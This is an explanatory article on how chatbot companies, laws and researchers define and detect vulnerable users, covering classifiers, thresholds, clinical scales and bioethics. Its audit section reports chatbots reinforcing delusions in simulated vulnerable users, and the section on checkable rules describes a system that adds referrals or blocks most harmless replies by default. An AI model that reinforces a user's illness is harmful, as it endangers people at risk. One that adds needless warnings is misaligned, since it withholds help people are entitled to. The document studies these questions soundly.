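# Defining the Vulnerable User in Chatbot Safety Policies and Classifiers

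## What a definition of the vulnerable user is for

In chatbot companies' safety policies and the laws that apply to those companies, a vulnerable user is someone considered more likely than other users to be harmed by a chatbot, or likely to be harmed more severely. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude will discuss nearly anything, and some people talk to them about their loneliness, delusions or thoughts of suicide. A reply that is harmless to most users may strengthen one person's delusion or another's dependence on the chatbot. Companies and lawmakers want to give people at higher risk extra protection, so they need a rule for identifying them.

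Such a rule can take several forms. A clinical threshold is a cut-off from psychiatry or psychology, such as a diagnosis or a questionnaire score. An age rule gives extra protection to everyone below a fixed age, usually 18. A behavioural risk score is a number or level that software computes from what people write and how they use the chatbot. Much of the effort so far has gone into suicidality, which covers suicidal ideation, plans and attempts. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, ranging from a passing wish to be dead to a plan with intent.

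### From a written policy to a flag

Whatever form the rule takes, software has to apply it in most cases, because no staff could read everything that users write. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company's classifiers must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which language models handle text. A classifier is a model that reads a message, a conversation or an account history and assigns it to a category.

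Policies first define the category, and their wording matters. OpenAI's guide to its moderation service, which other developers can use to screen text and images, has three categories for self-harm. One covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, another covers instructions and encouragement to carry it out, and a third covers content in which the speaker expresses an intention to harm themselves or says they are already doing so. Only the third is about the state of the person writing. Under Anthropic's broader written protocol on suicide and self-harm, detection systems should pick up people who may be expressing suicidal thoughts, people who want advice on helping somebody else, and people working with fiction in which suicide is a major theme. That breadth makes sense if the aim is to show a helpline wherever one might be useful, but it would include far too many people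 if the aim were to identify those in danger.

People then apply the policy by labelling thousands of texts as inside or outside the category. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the training data for the moderation model combine real-world text stripped of identifying details, expert labels, and synthetic examples that fill gaps. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier has no access to the policy and has to infer it from what the flagged texts have in common. So if the labellers read the policy differently from the people who wrote it, the classifier will reproduce the labellers' reading. It also has to be retrained whenever the policy changes.

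The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the written policy as an input along with the text and reason about whether the policy applies, so a developer can change the rule by editing a document. They are slower and cost more to run, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them. For self-harm, OpenAI combines the two methods in its own products. A small, fast classifier picks out anything that might be relevant, and a reasoning model then examines it.

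A classifier usually outputs a score. OpenAI's moderation service gives each category a number between 0 and 1, which expresses the model's confidence that the text belongs in that category. A score of 0.9 for self-harm intent does not mean that the writer has a 90% chance of self-harm, or that the case is more serious than one with a score of 0.6. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts, and OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate after updates to the model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that some replies the company should have blocked had reached users, usually because a classifier underestimated their severity, and that the company was adjusting its thresholds.

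### What happens after a flag

A flag has no effect until a policy attaches an intervention to it. The mildest intervention in common use is a banner with helpline details. On Claude.ai, a detection system separate from the chatbot displays the banner. If the user dismisses it, it does not reappear for about two hours. Anthropic tells users in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does.

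Changing the replies goes further, and the user may not notice it. OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models. When a classifier detects a problem, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing guidance the model receives with a conversation, though the example it published concerns spam and malware.

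When ChatGPT's software estimates that an account may belong to someone under 18, it limits content including graphic violence, romantic role play, depictions of self-harm and material on extreme dieting, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The same request can therefore get different answers depending on the user's estimated age. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult with a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager even for creative writing.

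Human review means a stranger reads a conversation the user may have thought was private. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff reviewing flagged conversations in context, including earlier behaviour, because automated systems can detect a signal without identifying what the person meant.

After a review, a company may alert someone the user knows. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name one person as a "trusted contact" in ChatGPT. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and reviewers then decide whether to send a short message. OpenAI aims to finish that review within an hour, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The message gives the general reason for concern but leaves out the conversation. Parents who have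 linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts, and Meta announced in July 2026 that it would alert parents too, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026).

The most severe measure is disabling the user's account. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over because, it says, younger people face a heightened risk from chatbots. If a user mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review. If the company confirms that the user is a minor, it disables the account, protecting minors by excluding them. OpenAI also bans people who use ChatGPT to plan violence and may report them to the police, but those measures protect others from the user and require a different definition.

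A mistaken banner makes the user click once more, but a mistaken alert tells a mother or a friend that someone may be suicidal when they are not. A company could reasonably use one classifier for both, with a low threshold for the banner and a high one for the alert. "Vulnerable" would then mean two different things in the same product.

### Messages, conversations, people and accounts

Definitions also differ in what they classify. A moderation service can score a single message. Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier scans the content of a conversation in progress. Age prediction sorts whole accounts, using signs such as the times of day when someone is active. OpenAI estimates the share of people active in a given week who show signs of suicidal planning, and gives a separate, lower figure for the share of messages that show signs of suicidal thinking.

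The share of vulnerable users can differ greatly from the share of messages that show vulnerability. Suppose that 100 people each send 50 messages in a week, and one of them sends five messages about wanting to die. One person in 100 then belongs to the category, but only one message in 1,000 does. Errors per message also add up for each person. Even if a classifier wrongly flags only one harmless message in 1,000, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages in a year can expect about one false flag.

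Assessing a small unit, such as a single message, can also miss signs of risk that appear in a larger one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a request that looks ordinary alone but means something else after earlier signs of distress, which may have come up in a separate conversation. In rare, high-risk cases, OpenAI addresses this by having a model write a short factual note about the earlier exchange, which the system keeps for a limited time.

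### Lasting traits and passing states

That time limit reflects a view about what vulnerability is. It may be a trait that lasts for years, such as a chronic illness or a history of suicide attempts, or a state, such as a crisis that begins on Friday night and has eased by Monday. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) stress how quickly states arise. A person who is not vulnerable in January may be vulnerable in March, after a diagnosis, a divorce or the loss of a job. They add that a person can be hard to mislead about facts but very susceptible to emotional attachment.

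Traits seem to matter. *Beyond Her* (2026) studied people who use role-play companion chatbots and found that the groups with psychological vulnerabilities had lower and more changeable emotion scores than the healthy group while using the chatbot, and that differences persisted afterwards. That alone does not show that the chatbot caused the gap, since these groups might well score lower even when not using one. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used simulated users with different vulnerabilities and found that risk depended on the combination of the user's profile, the purpose of the conversation and the particular chatbot. If real users resemble the simulated ones, a list of traits is not enough to identify who is at risk without some reference to the product.

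A rule for vulnerable users has to apply to a person for about as long as the vulnerability lasts. If a company permanently flags an account because of one bad week, it will keep restricting someone who has recovered. If it looks only at tonight's messages, it will miss a suicide attempt from last year. Age is simpler because being a minor ends on a known date, but companies may have to estimate it, and OpenAI tells users in *Age prediction in ChatGPT* that its prediction for an account can change over time.

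### How to measure a classifier's mistakes

Four measures describe how well a classifier applies a rule. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot one evening and 10 of them are at risk of suicide, so the base rate is 10%. The classifier flags 17 people, as follows.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of other people it does not flag, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 8 of 17, or about 47%. A company could truthfully advertise 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity even if more than half of its alerts concerned people who were not at risk.

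The nine people flagged by mistake are over-inclusion, and the two whom the classifier missed are under-inclusion. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If a lower threshold flags nine of the ten people at risk but also 27 of the other 90, sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity falls to 70%, and only a quarter of the flags are correct. Real base rates are far lower than 10%, which makes false alarms a larger share of all flags.

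All four figures depend on knowing who was really at risk. To determine that, researchers often use an expert's judgement of what a message expresses, and sometimes a clinical interview or what the person went on to do. A classifier's labels may closely match experts' readings of a text and still be poor predictors of who will attempt suicide.

### Five users

Five invented people will serve as test cases for each kind of rule. They are difficult for different reasons.

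A 16-year-old boy gave an adult's date of birth when he signed up for a chatbot. He uses it for homework and, late at night, to talk about a friendship that has gone wrong. An age rule needs only his age, which is wrong in his account record. Even his real age would not show whether he needs protection, since many 16-year-olds have such conversations and come to no harm.

A novelist is writing a book in which the main character dies by suicide. Her chatbot conversations contain pages of the character's despair, but she is in good spirits. She is hard to classify because some people who write about a fictional death are struggling themselves. Anthropic includes fiction among the ambiguous scenarios in its tests, along with research and indirect expressions of distress.

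An adult with bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression, has been well for three years and uses the chatbot to plan lessons. Another episode is possible, but this user currently has only the trait (the diagnosis) and not the state (an episode). They would probably be surprised if the chatbot treated a lesson plan as a sensitive subject.

A 74-year-old widower mentions, while discussing his garden, that he has put his affairs in order. He may have just updated his will, or he may be planning suicide. His age and bereavement are reasons for some concern, but they don't establish which he means. A follow-up question might reveal more than further analysis of the sentence.

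The person in the greatest danger of the five is a 29-year-old woman who is planning to end her life. She has written less about suicide than the novelist, and she asks the chatbot only practical questions, in an even tone, that other people ask for everyday reasons. She has no diagnosis on record and has never told the chatbot that she is unhappy, so there are no earlier signs of distress to change how her questions are understood.

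## Vulnerability as a group, a condition or a situation

Medical researchers, philosophers and lawmakers were arguing about who counts as vulnerable long before chatbots existed, and they have produced three main accounts. Someone may be vulnerable because they belong to a listed group, because they are less able than others to protect their own interests, or because of their situation. A policy would protect different people among the five invented users depending on which account it used.

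### Membership of a listed group

The best-known list of vulnerable groups is in the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on people published by a US national commission in 1979. The commission required informed consent from every participant and singled out racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people living in institutions for special attention. One way to protect these groups was to leave them out of the study. In *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012) find at least three reasons behind the list: some people may be unable to consent, some are easier to coerce or exploit, and some are more likely to come to harm. The commission did not explain how these reasons relate to one another.

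A list is easy to apply. An ethics committee can see from an application whether a study will recruit prisoners, and a company that knows its users' ages can apply an age rule. But being on a list is only a rough sign that any of the three reasons holds. Many lists would include the adult with bipolar disorder, who has been well for three years, while none would include the 29-year-old woman who is planning to end her life.

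Critics of the Belmont approach also object to its focus on consent. A better consent form does not protect participants from a dangerous experiment or a researcher with a conflict of interest. Similarly, a warning screen that a user clicks through does not stop a chatbot from encouraging delusions.

### Reduced capacity to protect oneself

Another approach is to ask what a particular person can do. *Vulnerability, ageism, and health* quotes the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie, who describes vulnerable people as having less capacity, power or control than others to protect their interests. According to *The concept of ‘vulnerability’ in research ethics*, Kenneth Kipnis identified six types of obstacle that prevent a person from consenting freely to take part in research. Three concern the person: poor understanding, a habit of deferring to others, and illness. The other three concern the person's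 surroundings, such as being under someone's legal authority or lacking something that only the study offers.

Robert Goodin's central claim in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) is that a person is always vulnerable to somebody in particular, with respect to some particular interest. He argued that the more one party can affect another's interests, the greater its responsibility to protect them. On that view, a company has a greater duty to a user who relies on its chatbot every night than to one who asks it for recipes. Goodin thought it made no difference how the dependence came about. Eva Kittay disagreed, and chatbots are a good example of why it might matter, since a company may itself have encouraged the dependence.

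Someone has to assess capacity person by person, and people hide their difficulties. A clinician who talked to the 29-year-old might find that despair had narrowed her judgement, but her messages are orderly and sensible. People who have capacity also come to harm. Rogers and colleagues add that Goodin's principle can justify too much interference, because it is about protecting people and includes little about supporting their ability to decide for themselves.

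### Layers and situations

The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna argues that vulnerability comes in layers and that labels hide them. In *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), an episode of the podcast Just Emergencies, she said that being a woman does not make anyone vulnerable, but that a woman acquires a layer of vulnerability if she has an unwanted pregnancy in a country that does not allow her to end it. Luna was speaking before Argentina changed its abortion law in December 2020. Poverty and illiteracy would add more layers, according to *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration*, which takes up her example.

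Luna describes a layer of vulnerability as a disposition that does harm only when something triggers it. Few lists of vulnerable groups would have included hospital staff, who were educated people, but in the Covid-19 pandemic a lack of protective equipment could turn their exposure into illness. Some layers also cascade, or bring on others. The 16-year-old's late-night conversations might make him lose sleep, and tiredness might then make the quarrel with his friend worse.

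Rogers and colleagues distinguish three overlapping kinds of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people, and it varies with age, health and disability. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances and may be brief or lasting. A flood might make an insured family in a rich country vulnerable for a few weeks, and an uninsured family in a poor country permanently so. Either kind may be potential, like the bipolar user's diagnosis, or may be causing need now, like an actual episode.

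Their third kind, pathogenic vulnerability, comes from abusive relationships or unjust institutions, and sometimes from attempts to help. Their example is the Australian government's intervention in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, which followed a 2007 inquiry into child sexual abuse. In their view, the government treated people at risk of harm as if they were also incompetent, and so created new vulnerabilities. A chatbot that ended the conversation at any mention of despair could do something similar on a small scale if a lonely user concluded that they had nobody left to tell.

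Luna admires this work but rejects fixed taxonomies, because circumstances change and people react differently to the same event. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* gives a practical reason to agree with her, which is that an ethics committee with a taxonomy may tick the boxes and look no further. But the situational account does not settle in advance who gets protection, and it requires a lot of information. To identify the widower's layers, a chatbot would have to know about his wife's death, his friends, his health and his finances, though he may have wanted to talk only about his garden.

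### What European law protects

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 defines vulnerable consumers by a list of characteristics. Courts normally judge a sales practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. Article 5(3) makes an exception for a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a trader could reasonably have foreseen that a practice would distort the economic behaviour of that group alone, courts judge it by its effect on the group's average member.

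Infirmity and age are group labels, while credulity is closer to reduced capacity. Poverty and grief are not on the list. The European Commission's 2021 guidance partly addresses this by treating the list as incomplete and accepting that a consumer may be vulnerable in one situation but not in another. The directive is about economic decisions, so it could apply to a companion app that pressed a lonely man to buy a subscription, but would hardly apply to a bad reply about suicide.

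Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers more kinds of harm. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, whether or not anyone intended this. It protects individuals as well as groups, and it is closer to Luna's account because it includes people's situations.

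The article still has gaps, and its list no longer includes credulity. The Act's recitals refer to an EU definition of disability that requires a long-term impairment, so the bipolar user probably qualifies. The boy and the widower can rely on their ages. The 29-year-old may have no protection, because a crisis that began a few weeks ago is neither a long-term impairment nor obviously a social or economic situation.

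Both provisions are prohibitions, so a company can comply by exploiting no one, without identifying which users are old or ill. Laws on minors and companion chatbots, however, require it to treat some users differently.

### Vulnerability created by the service

Natali Helberger, Marijn Sax and colleagues argued in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022) that the division between average and vulnerable consumers does not hold online. Unlike a shop poster, which looks the same to everyone, an online service can record how each customer behaves, test which messages work on whom and adjust what it shows, so it may find or create a weak moment in anybody. The researchers call this digital vulnerability and attribute it to the imbalance of power between the service and its users. They think regulators should start with how the service works and spend less effort sorting consumers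 into types.

The argument applies well to companion chatbots, which may remember what a user has confided and are available at any hour. It is less helpful with suicidality, because a design that is harmless to nearly everyone can be dangerous to a few users. A regulator who corrected the design would still want to identify those users.

### If everyone is vulnerable

Carol Levine and colleagues objected to broad accounts of vulnerability in 2004, arguing that the concept stops being useful when it applies to everyone. *Familiar ethical issues amplified* raises the same objection about research after disasters, when everybody in the area could claim to be vulnerable. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* adds that a universal account hides the specific needs of particular groups.

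One reply is that vulnerability has degrees. Everyone can go hungry, but few people in rich countries are in danger of starving today, and Goodin gave priority to those in dire need. *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (Luna, 2019) offers a procedure for ranking layers. In the interview, Luna explained that policymakers should identify the layers and what might trigger them, then consider how harmful and probable each one is and whether it could cascade. They should avoid making the layers worse, remove or reduce them where possible, and help people deal with them.

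A situational account can guide some policies. Luna reports that the 2016 international guidelines on health research adopted her approach. But an ethics committee examines one study at a time, while a chatbot company has to decide about enormous numbers of messages within seconds. Even sympathetic researchers have found layers hard to work with. *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19*, a study in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam, asked local informants to map vulnerabilities and often ended up with a list of groups. The researchers later worried that they had missed people that way.

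Some philosophers would drop the concept of vulnerability. In *Vulnerability as a normative concept*, Soofi (2026) sets out their argument that replacing "vulnerable" with "at risk of being negatively affected" would hardly change our obligations, because those obligations rest on consent or vital interests. Mackenzie replies that vulnerability is a basic feature of human life and is closely connected to needs that others have a duty to meet. Soofi thinks that dependence on others explains those duties more directly. Whoever is right, the sceptics' advice is useful for writing chatbot policy, because people labelling messages learn much more from "may attempt suicide in the next few days" than from "vulnerable".

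### The stigma of being on a list

Critics say that lists of vulnerable groups stigmatise the people in them. *Shared decision making in mental health* describes how researchers and clinicians treat people with mental illness as vulnerable by definition, although some may not be vulnerable in the relevant respect. The label can make them seem unable to decide for themselves. It can also lead researchers to exclude them from studies, so doctors know less about how to treat them. Rogers and colleagues report the same effect for children, pregnant women and the elderly.

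A defender of lists can reply that the alternatives also label people, but less openly. Anyone can read a list and dispute it, whereas a person may never find out that a company has inferred from their conversations that they are lonely and in debt. Luna's approach also allows group membership to count as one layer of vulnerability. Rogers and colleagues would keep the concept of vulnerability but judge interventions by whether they support a person's ability to act. That standard is a reason to ask the widower what he meant before alerting anyone else.

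### An audit with simulated users

How much of the risk comes from the person and how much from the situation is partly an empirical question. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) investigated it in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They gave a language model instructions to play users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each simulated user also had one of six intents:

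- to have a belief confirmed
- to get reassurance and avoid something feared
- to become close to the chatbot and rely on it
- to play down symptoms
- to get permission or help for something risky
- to glorify an extreme state

That made 30 profiles. Each was used in three conversations with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810, each up to ten exchanges long. Another model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

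Scores for concerning replies were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. However, OCD profiles became riskier when the user's intent was to depend on the chatbot or get help with a risky plan. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 had the worst. Simulated healthy adults with the same six intents got less concerning replies.

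By a rough estimate from the published test statistics, differences between chatbots account for about twice as much of the variation in scores as differences between vulnerabilities do. The pairing of vulnerability and intent accounts for nearly as much as vulnerability alone. So a diagnosis is informative, but in this experiment the choice of chatbot mattered more, which favours Helberger and colleagues' emphasis on design. A different selection of chatbots could change the proportions, and several of the companies have since released newer models.

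Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for what they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. In this loop, replies that would comfort most people reinforce the process behind one person's illness, and the effect builds up over several exchanges. For example, agreement may strengthen a delusion. Scores did rise as conversations went on. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's next five replies were also less concerning on average.

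Simulated users let researchers test nine products with the same invented person in a manic state, or rerun a conversation with one message changed, without endangering anybody. When 27 doctors reviewed a sample of the simulated exchanges, they rated 80% as broadly plausible or genuine. Their ratings of the chatbots' behaviour correlated only moderately with the automated scores (0.49), and even less with each other (0.41).

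But the audit used simulated users, so it measured what chatbots did and not whether anyone was harmed. It also doesn't show how often such conversations occur, because the model playing the user was instructed to provoke a failure. The researchers tested the underlying models without the extra safeguards that companies may add to their apps. The simulated users also reasoned in ways that matched their symptoms, whereas the 29-year-old gives no sign of hers. One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, which paid for the doctors' ratings and sells a chatbot that was not among the nine tested.

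### Real users of companion chatbots

*Beyond Her* studied the effects of role-play companions on 102 adults in Australia who already used them. It excluded anyone with a serious mental-health condition or in psychiatric treatment. For seven days, participants talked to characters on a platform the researchers had built, then stopped for seven days. The researchers used questionnaires on depression, loneliness and social anxiety to sort them into four groups: 57 healthy people, 12 with mainly anxiety, 10 with mild distress and 23 with high scores on all three.

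Mood tended to rise during a day's session in every group, though the rise in the anxious group could have been due to chance. Between the first and sixth days, the anxious participants' mood fell, while the healthy group's stayed fairly steady. Depression scores dropped over the week of use among the mildly distressed and among those with high scores on everything.

The researchers also report, and emphasize, that depression rose again in the mildly distressed group after the chatbot was taken away. This finding is based on ten people, and the published figures are inconsistent. The reported test statistic would normally correspond to a probability of about 0.29, not the stated 0.04, that chance alone would produce a change at least that large. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and people who score high on a depression questionnaire often score lower the next time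 anyway.

In the study, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 24% of the healthy group's exchanges, compared with 6% to 12% in the other three groups. Most of the flags were for violence or harassment, often in fictional scenes. Self-harm flags were rare in every group, at 0.4% of exchanges in the healthy group and 0.6% among those with high scores on all three questionnaires. A classifier that ranked these users by total flags would have put many healthy people who liked violent stories near the top.

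## Clinical thresholds

The study of companion-chatbot users sorted its participants with questionnaires, a method borrowed from clinical practice. Clinicians also make diagnoses and rank suicidal thoughts on a scale. Chatbot companies have adopted parts of these methods, but usually without the interview they depend on.

### Diagnosis and impairment

In the United States, clinicians diagnose mental disorders with the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, or DSM. It lists the symptoms of each disorder, how many of them a person must have and often for how long. A diagnosis of major depression, for example, requires at least five of nine symptoms over two weeks, including either low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure.

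For most mental disorders, a diagnosis requires that the symptoms cause "clinically significant" distress or impairment in social life, work or another important area. The American Psychiatric Association added this requirement to many diagnoses in 1994. Community surveys based on earlier editions of its diagnostic manual had found such high rates of mental disorder that critics suspected the criteria were counting normal reactions to difficult circumstances.

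A similar requirement would be useful in chatbot policy because most people have at least one psychiatric symptom (*The Significance of Clinical Significance*, Psychiatric Times, 2010). But the article acknowledges that "clinically significant" has no precise markers, and that most disorders have no clear boundary with normality at the mild end. Cooper's (2013) review of mistaken diagnoses discusses this as the "threshold problem". Clinicians have to use their judgement, often with help from relatives who can describe how the person is coping.

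The impairment criterion excludes few of the people in the community who would otherwise count as having major depression, presumably because anyone with five symptoms for two weeks is likely to be distressed. It also does not distinguish a disorder from an intense but normal response to a bad situation, since both involve distress. And it concerns harm that has already begun, so it can miss someone who is coping now but at risk of a crisis later.

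### The PHQ-9

Questionnaires replace some of this judgement with a numerical score. People taking the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. Mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The developers chose these thresholds partly because doctors would find them easy to remember.

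The usual cut-off for probable major depression is 10. When the developers compared 580 patients' scores with interviews by mental health professionals, this cut-off had a sensitivity and specificity of 88%. However, only 41 patients had major depression, so about 35% of those who scored 10 or more had it. About half of the other high scorers had a milder depressive disorder. Whether a company should count people with milder disorders as false alarms depends on what it plans to do for them.

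A small change in a definition can greatly change how many cases it detects. The PHQ-9 can also be used to diagnose major depression by counting symptoms instead of adding up points. This method detected 37% of cases when the developers counted only symptoms that patients had nearly every day, and 73% when they counted symptoms present on more than half the days. Specificity was still 94% under the looser definition.

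The ninth item asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. It counts toward a diagnosis if the person has had such thoughts at all, but it adds at most three points to the total score. Someone who had these thoughts nearly every day but no other symptoms would score 3, too low even for mild depression. The item also combines thoughts of death with thoughts of self-harm, so a positive answer does not show which the person had.

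### The Columbia scale

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale separates suicidal thoughts into levels. The table combines the labels in Family Practice Notebook, a reference work for doctors, with the responses that Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026) suggests for primary care.

| Level | What the person reports from the past month | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
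| 0 | No suicidal ideation | None for ideation |
| 1 | A wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up | Referral to mental health care |
| 2 | Thoughts of killing themselves, without a method, intent or plan | Referral to mental health care |
| 3 | Thoughts about how they might do it, without intent or a specific plan | Referral to mental health care |
| 4 | Some intention to act, without a specific plan | Mental health consultation and safety precautions |
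| 5 | A specific plan and the intention to carry it out | Mental health consultation and safety precautions |

The suggested response is more urgent at level 4, where intention begins, than at level 3. Everyone, including people who have just denied having suicidal thoughts, also answers a question about whether they have ever done anything, or prepared to do anything, to end their life. If they did so in the past three months, the suggested response is the same as for levels 4 and 5. If it was longer ago, the suggested response is a referral.

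Crisis lines need to know how soon someone may harm themselves. The US 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) defines a person as at imminent risk if staff believe that, without action, the person is likely to kill or seriously harm themselves in the very near future. Staff may conclude this when someone expresses a desire and an intention to die and is capable of acting on it. They also consider "buffers", such as support from other people.

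988 Lifeline staff must ask everyone whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. The network recommends asking within about five to seven messages in a text conversation. Sending emergency services against someone's will is a last resort, and the network wants a supervisor to help review every case in which staff send them.

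### What the companies have borrowed

OpenAI's guides to sensitive conversations, which it calls taxonomies, describe the signs of a problem and how ChatGPT should respond. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that more than 170 clinicians had supported its work on psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

The first taxonomy, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), uses psychiatric terms for symptoms. It covers signs that a user may be experiencing isolated delusions, psychosis or mania, but sets no minimum duration and does not require impairment. Omitting these criteria is sensible, because a chatbot should not wait to see whether a delusion lasts before it stops agreeing with it, but it makes the category broader than the corresponding diagnoses.

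The taxonomy has no separate category for depression. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and it believed its work on suicide already addressed the most acute depression. Someone with a PHQ-9 score of 16, no suicidal thoughts and no strong attachment to the chatbot would probably fit none of the three categories.

OpenAI uses two definitions for suicide. When it counts users, it looks for explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which roughly correspond to levels 4 and 5 on the Columbia scale. When it counts messages, it includes explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, so a wish to be dead might be enough. The definitions keep the clinical distinction between suicidal thoughts and the intent to act on them, but omit the scale's question about past behaviour and the crisis line's criterion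 of capability.

OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to the impairment criterion, although reliance on a chatbot is not a DSM diagnosis. It is the only category without an established disorder behind it, and OpenAI probably defines it by impairment because little else separates harmful reliance from enthusiasm. Many people use a chatbot every day without harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter threshold for users under 18.

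Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. A definition of vulnerability requires deciding which users belong in a category, and these figures do not show how often clinicians would agree on that.

Anthropic has adopted stricter clinical criteria in its protocol, but not for its classifier. The protocol refers to methods for evaluating the "specificity and imminency" of suicide risk. Specificity resembles the Columbia scale's progression from general thoughts to a definite plan, and imminence resembles the crisis line's "very near future". The protocol does not require a diagnosis or impairment, or name a scale or cut-off.

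These criteria apply when Anthropic learns about a user outside its automated detection, for instance from another person's report. The classifier behind the helpline banner uses a much broader definition. OpenAI also uses imminence as a standard, but for danger to others. In 2025, it reserved possible police referrals for imminent threats of serious physical harm to other people and was not referring self-harm cases.

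The law is also pushing companies towards clinical measures. *CA SB243*, a California law, requires operators of companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The Columbia scale is an obvious candidate, but it was designed for people who answer its questions, and a classifier can only use what users happen to write.

### Clinicians' judgement as checkable rules

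Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried to write clinicians' judgement down precisely enough for software to apply it. Their system checks a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. The researchers drafted the rules from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised them. There are four:

- If the user is in crisis or the conversation is about self-harm, the reply must include a US crisis or emergency number.
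- If severity is moderate or higher, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- The reply must never give a dose or instructions for a medicine that it names.
- In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behaviour or give a numerical target.

Severity is "crisis" if the message contains any of four warning signs, including thoughts of harming oneself or others and certain practical questions. Otherwise, severity is the higher of two grades, for distress and impairment, each ranging from none to high. Impairment counts only if it is connected to the person's symptoms or state of mind, so losing a job because a factory closed would not count by itself.

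A sudden spike in distress is a warning sign only if it concerns the person's life or self. "I can't take it anymore" would count if someone said it about their life, but not about a breakup. Some clinicians might disagree, since some people become suicidal after a breakup.

A language model answers fifteen factual questions about the exchange, such as how distressed the user is, and a text search checks whether the reply contains a recognised number. Fixed rules then turn these sixteen facts into a verdict. Lyu and colleagues used a mathematical solver to prove that the rules have the properties they intended, such as never reaching "crisis" without a warning sign, but the proof does not show that the language model got the facts right. Anyone who disputes a verdict can trace it to the rule and facts that produced it.

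The trainees gave the same severity level to only 59 of 94 messages, although they were within one level of each other on 89. In 52 cases where they disagreed about severity or something else, the researchers used the more experienced trainee's label. A larger panel might have written different rules.

The researchers also tested the system on replies to 500 health prompts that sounded risky but that most of a group of safety models had judged harmless. It left only 56 replies unchanged, blocked 80, and added a referral to a professional to 364. In 359 of the referrals, the language model could not determine the user's distress or impairment, and the system treats anything undetermined as high.

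Most of the verdicts depended on the assumption about undetermined facts. When Lyu and colleagues recalculated the results so that these facts triggered nothing, 471 replies passed unchanged. Facts may have been left undetermined because the short prompts contained too little information, or because the instructions did not specify whether an absence of evidence meant "none" or "undetermined". The researchers have not tested which. Both trainees chose to keep the cautious assumption after seeing its drawbacks.

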